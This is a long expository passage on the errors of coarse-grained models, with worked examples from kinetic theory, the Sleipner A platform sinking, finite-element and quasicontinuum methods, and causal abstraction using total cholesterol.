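Mathematicians have received the 2025 work very well. Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math Opens Up the Secrets* (2025) quotes one who calls the techniques "paradigm-shifting". Another thinks that Hilbert's original problem, which asks for axioms for physics in general, is "never going to be solved". Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026. The citation in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) mentions the derivation of Boltzmann's equation but not the step to the fluid equations.

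### Nearly all initial states

The tank with the 30 cm pump never overflows from any starting depth up to the rim. The theorem about the gas has exceptions, and makes them unlikely. Suppose we average the velocities of the spheres in some region. In the Navier–Stokes case, Deng, Hani and Ma bound the mean squared difference between this average and the Boltzmann prediction, both measured on the scale of the flow, by κ²ε^θ. A standard inequality then gives

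probability of missing by more than η ≤ κ²ε^θ/η².

For fixed κ and η, this goes to zero as ε does. Such states, which physicists call typical, are typical only relative to the probability distribution that the theorem assumes for the initial state.

Josef Loschmidt described the most famous exceptions in 1876. Suppose a gas starts in the left half of a box and spreads out. If someone then reversed every velocity exactly, each sphere would retrace its path and the gas would gather in the left half again. Newton's laws allow this, but Boltzmann's equation doesn't, because entropy, a measure of disorder, never decreases in its solutions. A second gas, prepared at random with the same density f as the reversed one, has the same state at the middle level but stays spread out. The commuting condition fails because no rule that uses only f can predict both futures.

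The difference is in the correlations. Two spheres that have just collided are moving away from a common point, so their velocities are related. Boltzmann's equation needs independence only between spheres that are about to collide, but reversing the velocities turns the first kind of pair into the second. These correlations are tiny on average over all pairs, but after the reversal they are between the very spheres that the equation needs to be independent. This is also why nobody could extend Lanford's theorem simply by restarting it at a later time. Lanford could assume near-independence for every arrangement of the spheres at the start, but the estimates give it only on average later.

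Such states are extremely rare. The motion of hard spheres preserves volume in the space of all their positions and velocities, so the states that will gather in the left half at a given later time take up the same share of that space as the states already there. For 100 spheres this share is at most about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. The reversal would also have to be extremely precise, because each collision multiplies a small error in direction by roughly the mean free path divided by the diameter, which is about 180 in air. After nine collisions, or little more than a nanosecond, an error of one part in 10²⁰ grows to the size of the motion itself.

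### A finite number of molecules

Real gases don't reach the limit. The Boltzmann theorem has an explicit condition for finite ε:

κ · A · t ≪ √(log log(1/ε)),

where A is the bound on the solution, t is the time, and any factor below 1 counts as 1. The sign ≪ means "much smaller than", and the theorem doesn't specify by how much. For the one-metre box of air, the right side is about 1.75 and κ alone is about 3.4 million.

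The condition is hard to satisfy even for a modest κ. If κ = 10, A and t are both 1, and the two sides only have to be equal, then log log(1/ε) must be 100 and the number of spheres has more than 10⁴³ digits. The theorem therefore gives no error bound for any gas that could exist.

That doesn't make the fluid equations doubtful for air. Engineers have tested them for a long time, and the true error is surely far smaller than this method of proof can show. The theorem explains why the equations work, but the evidence for using them on a particular wing still comes from measurement. (Computers also solve them only approximately, which adds a numerical error.)

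Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect bound, because density is an average over a finite number of molecules. The number of molecules in a small region typically varies by about its square root. A cube of air one micrometre wide holds about 25 million molecules, so its density fluctuates by about 0.02 per cent. A cube ten nanometres wide holds about 25, so its density fluctuates by about 20 per cent.

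### A gap too narrow for a fluid

Two parallel plates are one millimetre apart, with air between them, and one slides past the other at speed U. According to the fluid equations, the drag per unit area is μU/h, where μ is the air's viscosity and h is the gap. Kinetic theory gives μ ≈ ½ρcλ, where ρ is the air's density, c is the molecules' average speed and λ is their mean free path. Pumping out most of the air lowers ρ but raises λ by the same factor, so the predicted drag stays the same.

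At sea level the Knudsen number is about 0.00007 and the prediction is good. At about 1/150,000 of atmospheric pressure, the mean free path is 10 millimetres and the Knudsen number is 10. Most molecules now cross the gap without meeting another, and carry momentum straight from plate to plate. The drag is then about ¼ρcU. Dividing the fluid prediction by this gives

(½ρcλU/h) / (¼ρcU) = 2λ/h = 20.

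The fluid equations overestimate the drag about twentyfold, although Boltzmann's equation still applies. Engineers can correct the error in this example by letting the gas in the model slip past the plates, but they have to calculate the amount of slip from the mean free path, which is not one of the fluid quantities.

### When a coarse description has closure

The fluid description works when the current values of its three quantities are enough to predict their later values. A coarse description with this property has *closure*. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, uses closure to say when a level of description is well defined, in physics and other sciences.

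Neither coarse level of the gas is automatically closed. The exact equation for the density of single spheres contains the density of pairs, whose equation contains the density of triples, and so on. Molecular chaos ends the chain by making the pair density a product of single-sphere densities. At the fluid level, the change in momentum depends on ∫ v v f dv, which ρ, u and T determine when f is a local Maxwellian, but not in general. Both closures depend on collisions leaving the fine state in a predictable statistical form.

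For a *Markov chain*, a system whose next state depends only on its present one through fixed probabilities, there is an exact test. Suppose we merge the states into blocks. The chain is *lumpable* if, for every pair of blocks A and B,

the probability of moving from x into B is the same for every state x in A.

If this condition holds, the current block determines the probabilities of the next block, and the merged system is a Markov chain for any starting state. The condition is the commuting condition with probabilities instead of definite next states.

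Suppose a system moves to state B with probability 0.1 at each step from state A1 and 0.3 from state A2, and otherwise stays where it is. It never returns from B. Merging A1 and A2 into a single state A breaks the condition, though someone might still give A the average leaving probability of 0.2.

| Start or model | Chance of still being in A after ten steps |
|---|---|
| Real chain, from A1 | 34.9 per cent |
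| Real chain, from A2 | 2.8 per cent |
| Real chain, from either with equal chance | 18.8 per cent |
| Coarse model with 0.2 | 10.7 per cent |
| Coarse model with 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.8 to 34.9 per cent |

In the model with a leaving probability of 0.2, it is a theorem that the chance of leaving A within ten steps is at least 85 per cent. This is false for the real chain if it starts from A1, and even if it starts from an equal mixture, for which 0.2 is exactly right on the first step. A system that has stayed in A is more likely to be in A1, so the leaving probability falls to 0.1875 on the second step and keeps falling towards 0.1. The model misses this fall because the coarse state A doesn't record how long the system has been there.

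The range from 0.1 to 0.3 is sound because the leaving probability is 0.1p + 0.3(1 − p), where p is the chance of being in A1, and this lies in the range for every p. The coarse model has to allow a different value at each step, because no single value matches both 0.2 and 0.1875. We can use it to prove that the chance of leaving within ten steps is at least 65 per cent, which is true however the system starts.

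Suppose we change the example so that whenever the system stays in A, it moves to A1 or A2 with equal chance. If it also starts in A1 or A2 with equal chance, the average leaving probability of 0.2 is correct at every step while it remains in A. The average is still wrong on the first step for a system that starts in A1. Collisions have a similar effect in a gas. They keep restoring the statistical form that the coarse equation requires, as long as the gas doesn't start in an exceptional state.

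Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend the idea to systems whose future may depend on their whole past. They compare two ways of sorting histories. One puts two fine histories together if they give the same probabilities for the coarse future. The other does the same with coarse histories. From these they define three kinds of closure:

- *Informational closure*: the coarse past predicts the coarse future as well as the fine past does.
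- *Causal closure*: the two ways of sorting give the same groups, so no fine detail makes a further difference to the coarse future.
- *Computational closure*: merging the groups that matter for predicting the fine system gives the groups for the coarse one.

The first two are equivalent and imply the third. If the fine past adds nothing to the prediction, two fine histories give the same coarse future exactly when their coarse versions do, so the groups match. If two histories give the same probabilities for the whole fine future, they also give the same probabilities for the coarse future, because the coarse future is a function of the fine one. Each fine group therefore lies inside one coarse group.

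In the example without remixing, the fine sorting separates A1 from A2. The coarse sorting can only separate histories by how long they have stayed in A, so the groups differ and closure fails. Rosas and colleagues' example of closure is a computer that runs c = a + b, where the result doesn't depend on the spins of the electrons in its transistors. Closure is always relative to what the coarse level describes. For example, the instruction-level model of a processor predicts its registers but not its timing, and Spectre exploited the timing.

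Rosas and colleagues warn that if part of the system is unobserved, these groups give the best available predictions but don't necessarily show what would happen if someone intervened.

### Bounding physics that nobody knows

Testing for closure this way requires a fine model, which physicists often don't have. They use *effective theories*, which describe what happens at one scale and represent the influence of smaller scales with a few measured constants, such as a fluid's viscosity.

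In particle physics they can often estimate how much is left over. In 1934 Enrico Fermi described radioactive beta decay as if the particles involved all met at a single point. In fact they exchange a heavy particle, the W boson, which experimenters found only in 1983. At energy E, exchanging a particle of mass M contributes a term proportional to

1/(M² − E²) = (1/M²)(1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …),

in units where mass and energy are the same. Fermi's theory keeps only the first term and treats its size as a constant to be measured. When a muon decays, E is at most about 0.106 and M is about 80.4, in billions of electronvolts. The first neglected term is therefore less than two parts in a million, and a physicist could have made a similar estimate for any assumed M without knowing what the heavy particle was.

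The estimate works like an abstraction error, but it depends on the assumption that any undiscovered particles are heavy compared with the energies in use and do not interact unusually strongly. It might not account for a light particle that interacts very weakly.

### No general method

Mathematicians took more than a century to connect the particle and fluid descriptions of a gas, and there is a proof that no general method can do such work automatically. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf studied infinite flat grids of quantum particles in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours. They proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary description of the interactions and always decide correctly whether the grid has a *spectral gap*, which is a difference between its lowest energy and the energies just above it. Whether there is a gap strongly affects how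 a material behaves at low temperatures.

The proof encodes a computer program in the interactions, so that the gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So no procedure can determine the large-scale property in every case, even though the fine level is completely known and the property has a definite answer.

The grids in the proof are contrived, and each particle needs an enormous number of possible states. The result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular material has a gap, just as the lack of a perfect program analyser didn't prevent Astrée from checking the A340's software. It does limit what simulations can establish. A computer can in principle calculate the energies for any finite grid, but some of these systems appear to have no gap until the grid reaches some enormous size, and then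 a gap appears. Without a further theorem about the system, no finite series of increasingly large simulations can rule out such a change.

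## The Sleipner A platform and errors in engineering calculations

Even when equations describe a structure well, engineers can rarely solve them exactly. They divide the structure into simple pieces and have a computer solve an approximate version of the equations. This version is coarser than the equations, just as the equations are coarser than the structure. In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, sank because of errors in both steps, from the structure to the equations and from the equations to the approximate version.

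### The sinking

The base was 110 metres high and had 24 hollow cells, four of which rose as shafts to carry the deck. The narrow triangular spaces between neighbouring cells, called *tricells*, were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had water pressing on one side and could have an air-filled shaft on the other.

On 23 August the builders, Norwegian Contractors, were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. This meant taking it about 20 metres deeper than it would stand in use. With about 5 metres to go, a tricell wall cracked, and water entered a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. Lindberg, in *Sleipner A GBS*, reports that all 22 people aboard got off unhurt in the 18 minutes before the base sank. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the cost of the structure at $180 million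 and the total loss at about $700 million.

Statoil, the platform's owner, investigated the failure with advice from the research institute SINTEF, which blamed a combination of a serious error in the finite-element analysis and poorly anchored steel in a critical zone.

### Finite elements on a cable

The *finite-element method* approximates the shape a structure takes under load by finding the shape with the least energy among those built from simple pieces, called elements. A cable shows how this can go wrong.

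Suppose a tight cable has length 1 and tension 1, and carries a load of 1 spread evenly along it. Its sag u at distance x from the left end satisfies −u″ = 1, so

u = x(1 − x)/2 and u′ = ½ − x.

Because the tension is 1, the slope at the left end equals the vertical force on the support. That force is ½, as it must be if two supports share a load of 1 equally.

Now allow only shapes made of two straight pieces that meet in the middle. The energy of a shape v is

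J(v) = ½∫v′² dx − ∫v dx.

If the middle sags by m, this comes to 2m² − m/2, which is smallest at m = 1/8. The true cable also sags by 1/8 at the middle, so the displacement there is exact. But the left piece has a constant slope of 1/4, which gives half the true force at the support.

| Equal pieces | Slope at the support | Error in the force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.375 | 25% |
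| 8 | 0.4375 | 12.5% |
| 32 | 0.484 | 3.1% |

The same calculation can give a more accurate value for the force. The method assigns each piece's load to its two ends, so with two pieces it puts ¼ directly on each support. Adding this to the ¼ from the slope gives exactly ½.

### The missing shear

A tricell wall under water pressure behaves much like the cable. The *shear force*, which tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next, is zero in the middle and rises steadily to half the total load at each end. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a reworking of the problem by NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, uses a simplified wall that spans 5 metres. For a pressure p, a hand calculation gives a shear force at each end of 2.5p for every metre of the wall's height.

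The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 elements. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructs their decisions from internal reports and interviews. They made the walls thinner to save weight, then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They shortened these walls by filling in the corners, which left four elements along each wall instead of six. Some of the elements were also skewed. Consultants reviewed the skewed elements and recommended changes elsewhere, but the team kept those in the tricells, whose angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees. According to the handbook they used, results were generally good up to 45 degrees.

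*The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform*, a student paper (Barry, 2013), reports that the analysis gave one stress value per element and that the engineers used a parabola to extend these values to the end of the wall. The true shear follows a straight line.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported that Statoil's investigators found the calculated shear forces were only 53 per cent of the correct values, an underestimate of 47 per cent. Other accounts give 43 or 45. NAFEMS tried a similar distorted mesh and got an error of about 48 per cent at the point where the program calculates an element's stress. Rectangular elements would have given exactly the right average across the wall at that point. Using the distorted mesh's value as the shear at the end of the wall raised the error to 62 per cent. The forces at the corners of the elements gave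 the correct shear at the wall's end on every mesh, as they do for the cable.

Because the calculated shear was too low, the design included too little steel. The stirrups, steel ties that run between a wall's faces and hold it together under shear, stopped just below where the wall broke. Wackers found that the engineers had considered putting a minimum amount of steel at every level but rejected the idea because it would have added cost and weight, and they trusted the calculations. A one-metre bar across each corner was also too short. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood about 20 more metres of water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the bars had been half a metre longer.

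Wackers argues that the designers made no error by the standards they worked to, because no rule forbade skewed elements and every review passed the design. That is fair about the mesh, which was a matter of judgement. But a hand calculation of the shear needed no such judgement and would have given nearly twice the computed value. Statoil's team noted that the project had included few independent checks of the computer's results.

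### Why convergence does not vouch for one mesh

The finite-element method has a strong mathematical guarantee. For the cable, any shape v with fixed ends satisfies

J(v) − J(u) = ½∫(v′ − u′)² dx.

So the shape with the least energy is also the one whose slope is closest to the true slope, measured over the whole length. This is the *best-approximation property*, and similar results hold for elastic solids if the elements fit together without gaps. The property compares the answer only with others that the same mesh allows. The pair of straight pieces above is the best of all pairs that meet in the middle, but it still gets the force at the support wrong by half.

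Smaller elements allow closer shapes, so the error shrinks to zero as the mesh does. A typical theorem has the form

error ≤ C·h,

where h is the width of the largest element. But C depends on the unknown solution and on how distorted the elements are, so the theorem gives no figure for any particular mesh. Sharp inside corners, like those at the ends of the tricell walls in the model, make matters worse. The equations give infinite stress there, and convergence slows down.

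Engineers often refine a mesh once to see whether the answer changes, but this check can mislead them when the meshes are coarse. In one NAFEMS test, an error in the bending moment grew when the mesh went from two elements per edge to four. On the coarsest meshes of the whole tricell, one common way of adding up the stresses gave the shear the wrong sign.

### Error estimates after the calculation

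An engineer can also estimate the error from the computed solution. The method that needs the least computation smooths out the jumps in stress between elements and treats the difference between the smoothed and original stresses as the error. This often works well, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate. For example, if a load pushes the left half of the cable down and the right half up equally hard, the middle stays where it is, and the two-piece model is flat. The stress in the model then has no jumps, so the estimated error is zero, although the real cable bends in both halves.

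Other methods measure how far the computed stresses fail to balance the load, inside each element and across its edges. The true error is at most some constant times this imbalance. Unless the constant can be calculated, engineers can use the estimate to decide where to refine the mesh, but not to get a numerical bound on the error.

William Prager and John Synge found a way to avoid the unknown constant in 1947. Let w be the computed shape, and let σ be any distribution of force that balances the load exactly at every point, even if no real shape of the cable would produce it. Then

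∫(σ − w′)² dx = ∫(u′ − w′)² dx + ∫(σ − u′)² dx.

The left side contains only known quantities, and it can't be smaller than the first term on the right, which is the square of the true error. For the cable, σ must be c − x for some c, so that it falls by 1 from one end to the other. Suppose an engineer guesses c = 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5. The left side is then about 0.0308, so the error is at most 0.176. The true error is 0.144. Since the computed slope is only 0.25, the engineer could tell from either figure that the mesh is far too coarse.

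This bound covers the error over the whole structure. To bound the error in the force at one section, an engineer generally has to solve a second problem to find how errors elsewhere affect that force. Even then, the bound covers only the difference between the finite-element solution and the exact solution of the equations. If the equations treat concrete as perfectly elastic, as they did in the Sleipner analysis, the bound can't show what happens when the concrete cracks.

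### Ghost forces where two models meet

The *quasicontinuum method* combines an atomic model and a continuum model in one simulation. It tracks individual atoms where their positions matter, such as at the tip of a crack in a metal, and uses the continuum further away, where it is accurate enough and takes much less computation. The method's original version produced forces at the join that neither model produces on its own.

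Suppose each atom in an endless, evenly spaced row attracts its second neighbours with a force T. The forces between nearest neighbours cancel throughout, so we can ignore them. In the atomic model, the second neighbours on either side of an atom pull it in opposite directions with force T, so it stays put.

In the continuum model, the energy depends only on the gaps between adjacent atoms. A gap of width r contributes φ(2r), where φ(d) is the energy of two second neighbours at distance d. Widening the gap by a small amount increases 2r by twice as much, so each gap pulls its two ends together with a force of 2T. Every atom has a gap on each side, and the forces again balance.

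Atoms up to number 0 are now treated as atomic and those from number 1 onwards as continuum. The original method splits each bond's energy equally between its two atoms, then replaces the continuum atoms' shares with continuum energy. The bonds from −1 to 1 and from 0 to 2 cross the join, so they keep only half their energy and pull with T/2. The gap between 0 and 1 gets half the continuum energy and pulls with T.

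| Atom | Pull to the right | Pull to the left | Net force to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | T | T | 0 |
| −1 | T/2 | T | −T/2 |
| 0 | T/2 + T | T | +T/2 |
| 1 | 2T | T/2 + T | +T/2 |
| 2 | 2T | 2T + T/2 | −T/2 |
| 3 | 2T | 2T | 0 |

The four *ghost forces* widen the gap between −1 and 0 and narrow the one between 1 and 2, although the real row would not move. Dobson and Luskin (2008) derive the same pattern in *An Analysis of the Effect of Ghost Force Oscillation on Quasicontinuum Error*. They point out that the joined model's total energy is exactly right whenever the atoms are evenly spaced. But a force depends on how the energy changes when one atom moves, which makes the spacing uneven.

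They also prove that as the atoms become smaller and more numerous, the error in the atoms' positions shrinks to zero, but the error in the stretching at the join persists in a narrower region. This can matter a good deal in the study of fracture. Shapeev (2010), in *Consistent Energy-Based Atomistic/Continuum Coupling*, notes that models with ghost forces significantly underestimate how far a material can stretch before it becomes unstable.

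The *patch test* detects the problem by stretching the whole model evenly and checking that no net force acts on any atom. Engineers first used the test to see whether a patch of irregular finite elements could reproduce an even stretch.

One correction, the quasi-nonlocal method, changes how the energy of atoms near the join is calculated. It passes the patch test when forces reach only to second neighbours. When they reach third neighbours, *Energy-based ghost force removing techniques for the quasicontinuum method* (2009) found an error that did not vanish with refinement. Shapeev's method assigns energy bond by bond. A bond wholly inside the continuum gets continuum energy, averaged along its length, and every other bond keeps its exact energy. Under a uniform stretch, each bond of either kind pulls equally hard on its two ends, so all the forces cancel. Shapeev proved this for forces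 between pairs of atoms in one and two dimensions. *A Computational and Theoretical Investigation of the Accuracy of Quasicontinuum Methods* (2010) listed three dimensions, and forces that involve many atoms at once, as open problems.

Force-based methods calculate the force on each atom from whichever model the atom belongs to. Most of them have no ghost forces, but the forces no longer come from a single energy function, so atoms that move around and return to their starting positions can gain energy without any outside source.

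### Verification, validation and safety factors

Standards for engineering simulation, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 10, divide verification into two parts. Code verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, using the patch test and problems with known answers. Calculation verification estimates the numerical error in a particular model. Validation then compares the model's predictions with experiments.

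The missing shear at Sleipner was a failure of calculation verification. The design also failed on validation, because the formula for the wall's strength did not fit the real concrete. Collins and colleagues found that the design rules greatly overestimated the shear resistance a wall gains from compression along it. Engineers express these strengths as a *head*, the height of water that would produce the pressure at which the wall fails.

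| | Head of water (metres) |
|---|---|
| Pressure the wall had to withstand | 70 |
| The same with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 |
| Failure according to the design rules | 120 |
| Actual failure | about 65 |
| Failure according to the later analysis | 62 |

Since 120 is more than 105, the wall might have passed even with the correct shear. Statoil's team also concluded that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, though its reason was that the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

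Besides refining the mesh, the later analysis by Collins and Vecchio used a model of cracking concrete based on years of laboratory tests. Its first run put the failure at 62 metres. They were explaining a failure that had already happened, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction. But Norwegian Contractors had eight full-scale sections tested, and the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the tests confirmed the cause.

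A safety factor allows for loads somewhat heavier than expected, somewhat weaker concrete, imperfect workmanship and modest errors in calculation. A factor of 1.5 covers a force up to 50 per cent higher than the calculated one. The true shear was 1/0.53, or 1.89, times the calculated shear, and the design rules overstated the wall's strength by a factor of 120/65, or 1.85. Each error alone exceeded 1.5, and if the two simply multiply, the wall needed a factor of about 3.5. The designers could not make the walls much thicker as a precaution, as they could have on land, because the base had to be light enough to float.

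Some standards now require evidence when engineers use a formula outside its usual range. The offshore concrete standard from DNV (2018), a Norwegian certification company, requires tests to support its shear-strength formula for concrete grades above 65 megapascals.

Finding every fault in the software would have taken too long, so the engineers designed the replacement base by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era. They had built most of it before the new computer results arrived. Barry reports that the new tricell joint, which had much more steel, was 70 per cent stronger in tests. If the old joint failed at 65 metres, the new one would fail at about 110.

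## Cholesterol and the effect of an ambiguous intervention

The coarse models discussed so far predict what a system does under given conditions, but doctors often need to know what will happen if they change one of those conditions. A coarse variable that predicts well can still mislead them, because there may be several different ways to change it at the fine level. The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds of cholesterol that were thought to have opposite effects on heart disease.

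### Setting a variable from outside

A *structural causal model* gives each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and from outside influences that the model treats as random, such as a person's genes. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The model therefore gives one probability distribution for the undisturbed system and another for each intervention.

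Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. If LDL cholesterol helps to cause heart disease, then learning that a patient has heart disease makes high LDL more likely. But causing heart disease in some other way would not change the patient's LDL, because heart disease doesn't appear in the equation for LDL.

### One total, two treatments

The usual theory assumes that it makes no difference how someone sets a variable. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines show that this assumption fails for a sum. In their hypothetical model, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Each is either high or low, and a person with one high and one low has a "medium" total.

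| LDL | HDL | Total | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 40% |
| low | high | medium | 12% | 10% |
| high | low | medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | high | high | 8% | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a 10 per cent chance of heart disease if the treatment raises HDL and lowers LDL, and an 80 per cent chance if it does the opposite. The rate in the whole population is about 48 per cent, so the same intervention can lower or raise the risk. Among people whose total cholesterol is already medium, the rate is 61 per cent, which differs from the rate under either treatment.

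A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If every treated patient takes a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL, the trial correctly finds a rate of 10 per cent. Nothing in its data shows that another drug with the same effect on the total would lead to 80 per cent. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give this as the reason why early diet experiments disagreed about whether higher total cholesterol caused heart disease or prevented it. (Drugs that raise HDL have since mostly failed to prevent heart disease in trials, so HDL may not be protective after all. The logic of the example doesn't depend on this.)

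Methods that infer causes from data can also go wrong. In Spirtes and Scheines's model, HDL causes a second disease and LDL causes a third. Both diseases are correlated with total cholesterol but not with each other. If total cholesterol caused the second disease, its connection to the third would make the two diseases correlated. A standard algorithm therefore infers that changing the total has no effect on the second disease. This inference would be valid if there were only one way to change the total, but a treatment that changes it by raising HDL increases the chance of the second disease from 20 to 90 per cent. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous interventions, the algorithm instead returns "can't tell".

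Two correlated variables may have no correct causal arrow between them in either direction. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, but modeling either one as a cause of the other gives wrong predictions about interventions.

### The sound answer is a range

Suppose a patient's risk score is 2L − H, where L is the LDL level and H is the HDL level, and total cholesterol is T = L + H. The numbers are only illustrative.

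| L | H | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

A coarse model that gives a single score for "set the total to 200" must be wrong about at least one of the two patients. As with the tank, the solution is for the model to return a set that contains every possible result. Suppose LDL always makes up between half and three quarters of the total, whatever the treatment. Since H = T − L, the score is 3L − T, which lies between T/2 and 5T/4. A total of 200 gives a score from 100 to 250, and a total of 160 gives a score from 80 to 200.

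These ranges overlap, so the coarse model can't prove that reducing the total from 200 to 160 lowers the risk, and for some patients it doesn't. A patient who goes from L = 100 and H = 100 to L = 120 and H = 40 has a lower total but twice the risk. The model can prove that reducing the total from 200 to below 80 lowers the risk for every patient, since the highest possible score is then below 100.

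Spirtes and Scheines consider the whole range the most informative answer when we know nothing more about the treatment. Extra knowledge can narrow the range. If every available treatment leaves LDL at exactly three quarters of the total, the score is always 5T/4, and doctors can safely regard the total as a cause.

Setting the total also has a definite effect if the outcome depends only on the total. In a second version of Spirtes and Scheines's model, both combinations of HDL and LDL that make a medium total give a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on the second disease is still ambiguous, because that disease depends on HDL alone.

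### Definitions of causal abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general condition for two causal models to agree. Let P be the distribution of the fine model and Q that of the coarse model, and let ω be a map that matches each fine intervention with a coarse one. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine model if

α(P under do(i)) = Q under do(ω(i)) for every allowed fine intervention i.

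This is the commuting condition with an intervention in place of a time step. Total cholesterol fails it. Setting L to 150 and H to 50 must match "set the total to 200", and so must setting both to 100. The equation can't hold for both interventions, because its left side differs between them while its right side stays the same.

Some sums do meet the condition. Suppose that two causes W₁ and W₂ affect two outcomes:

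Z₁ = 3W₁ + W₂ and Z₂ = −W₁ + W₂.

The effects of W₁ add up to 3 − 1 = 2, and those of W₂ add up to 1 + 1 = 2. So Z₁ + Z₂ = 2(W₁ + W₂), and a coarse model that contains only the two sums is exact, even though W₁ + W₂ doesn't determine Z₁ or Z₂ individually. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for averages of any number of variables in such linear systems, if each cause has the same total effect and interventions set all the causes, all the outcomes, or both. The risk score fails because LDL has an effect of 2 and HDL has an effect of −1.

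They also require ω to preserve order, so if one fine intervention adds to another, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. Otherwise a coarse model could get every distribution right and still misrepresent the intervention. In one of their examples, X₁ and X₂ always cancel without intervention, so their sum is 0, but in the coarse model the sum varies without intervention. All the distributions agree if "do nothing" at the fine level is matched with "set the sum to 0" at the coarse level, and "set X₂ to 0" with "do nothing", but the coarse model then represents an untouched system as an altered one.

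Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found this definition too permissive. Under it, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if their outside influences never vary and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, because only one outcome on each side has to match. Beckers and Halpern's first repair, the *uniform transformation*, requires a match for every possible distribution of the outside influences.

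The modeller is still free to choose ω. Suppose that in one model X₂ copies X₁, and the only interventions set X₁. In a second model, X₁ and X₂ are unconnected, and the only interventions set both to the same value. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although X₁ affects X₂ only in the first.

In a *τ-abstraction*, named after Beckers and Halpern's symbol for the abstraction map, the map itself determines ω, which matches fine interventions to coarse ones. A fine intervention matches a coarse one only if the fine states it leaves possible map onto exactly the coarse states that the coarse intervention leaves possible. Setting L to 150 and H to 50 matches setting the total to 200, but setting only L to 150 matches no coarse intervention, because the total could still be anything from 150 upwards. Every coarse state must also describe at least one fine state, which stops a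 modeller from adding coarse behaviour that has no basis in the fine model.

A modeller could still satisfy this definition by allowing very few interventions. A *strong abstraction* has to work for every fine intervention that has a coarse match, and every coarse intervention must have a fine match. Some useful models fail this test. For example, suppose the fine model records an object's speed, height and mass, and the coarse model records its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so by the rule above it matches doing nothing in the coarse model, even though changing the mass changes the energies. The coarse model is still a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions set speed, height and mass together.

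Finally, a *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction in which the fine variables fall into separate groups, and each coarse variable depends on one group. Beckers and Halpern expected this definition to be the most useful in practice, and conjectured that, given a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) describe strong abstractions that are not constructive. They consider a two-dimensional space in which three directions represent three concepts, so the concepts can't each have their own variable. Researchers also apply causal abstraction to neural networks, where concepts often overlap like this.

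### Worst-case and average errors

Scientific models rarely meet any of these conditions exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses a climate model as an example. The fine level has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points across the equatorial Pacific. The coarse level has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and El Niño is one value of the temperature variable. Wind fields that count as the same coarse pattern don't always lead to the same temperature pattern.

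The error for one intervention is the distance between the two sides of the commuting condition. Beckers and colleagues first take the largest error over all interventions and outside conditions. Their probabilistic version averages over the outside conditions but still uses the worst intervention. A third version also averages over the different ways of carrying out a coarse intervention, weighted by how likely each is. A heater with a fan almost never brings a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so that way of heating the room gets little weight.

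Averages can hide large errors. Suppose doctors tell patients to reach a total cholesterol of 200. Nine in ten follow a diet that gives L = 100, H = 100 and a score of 100. The rest follow one that gives L = 150, H = 50 and a score of 250.

| Predicted score | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 75 | 75 |
| 115 (the mean) | 27 | 135 |
| 100 | 15 | 150 |

The prediction with the lowest average error does not account for the patients at greatest risk. It also depends on how many patients follow each diet. If half the patients followed the second diet, the average error of predicting 100 would rise from 15 to 75.

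### Adding up errors across several levels

Modellers often simplify in stages and compare each new model only with the one before. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that two exact transformations in a row make another exact transformation, so this practice is safe when every stage is exact.

Beckers and colleagues show that the error bound depends on whether a model is abstracted or approximated first. If the exact abstraction comes first and the coarse model is then approximated with error e, the total error is at most e. If the fine model is approximated first, with error e, the bound is k·e, where k is the largest factor by which the abstraction map stretches the difference between the predictions of the fine model and its approximation. For example, if LDL and HDL can each be wrong by 10, their total can be wrong by 20, so k is 2.

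With some common measures of error, the errors from successive simplifications don't add up. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives an example with two air conditioners that affect the temperature reading in a room. The settings and the reading all run from 1 to 100. The first simplification ignores the second air conditioner's effect, and the next ignores the effects of both. The middle column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, when both air conditioners are set to 100.

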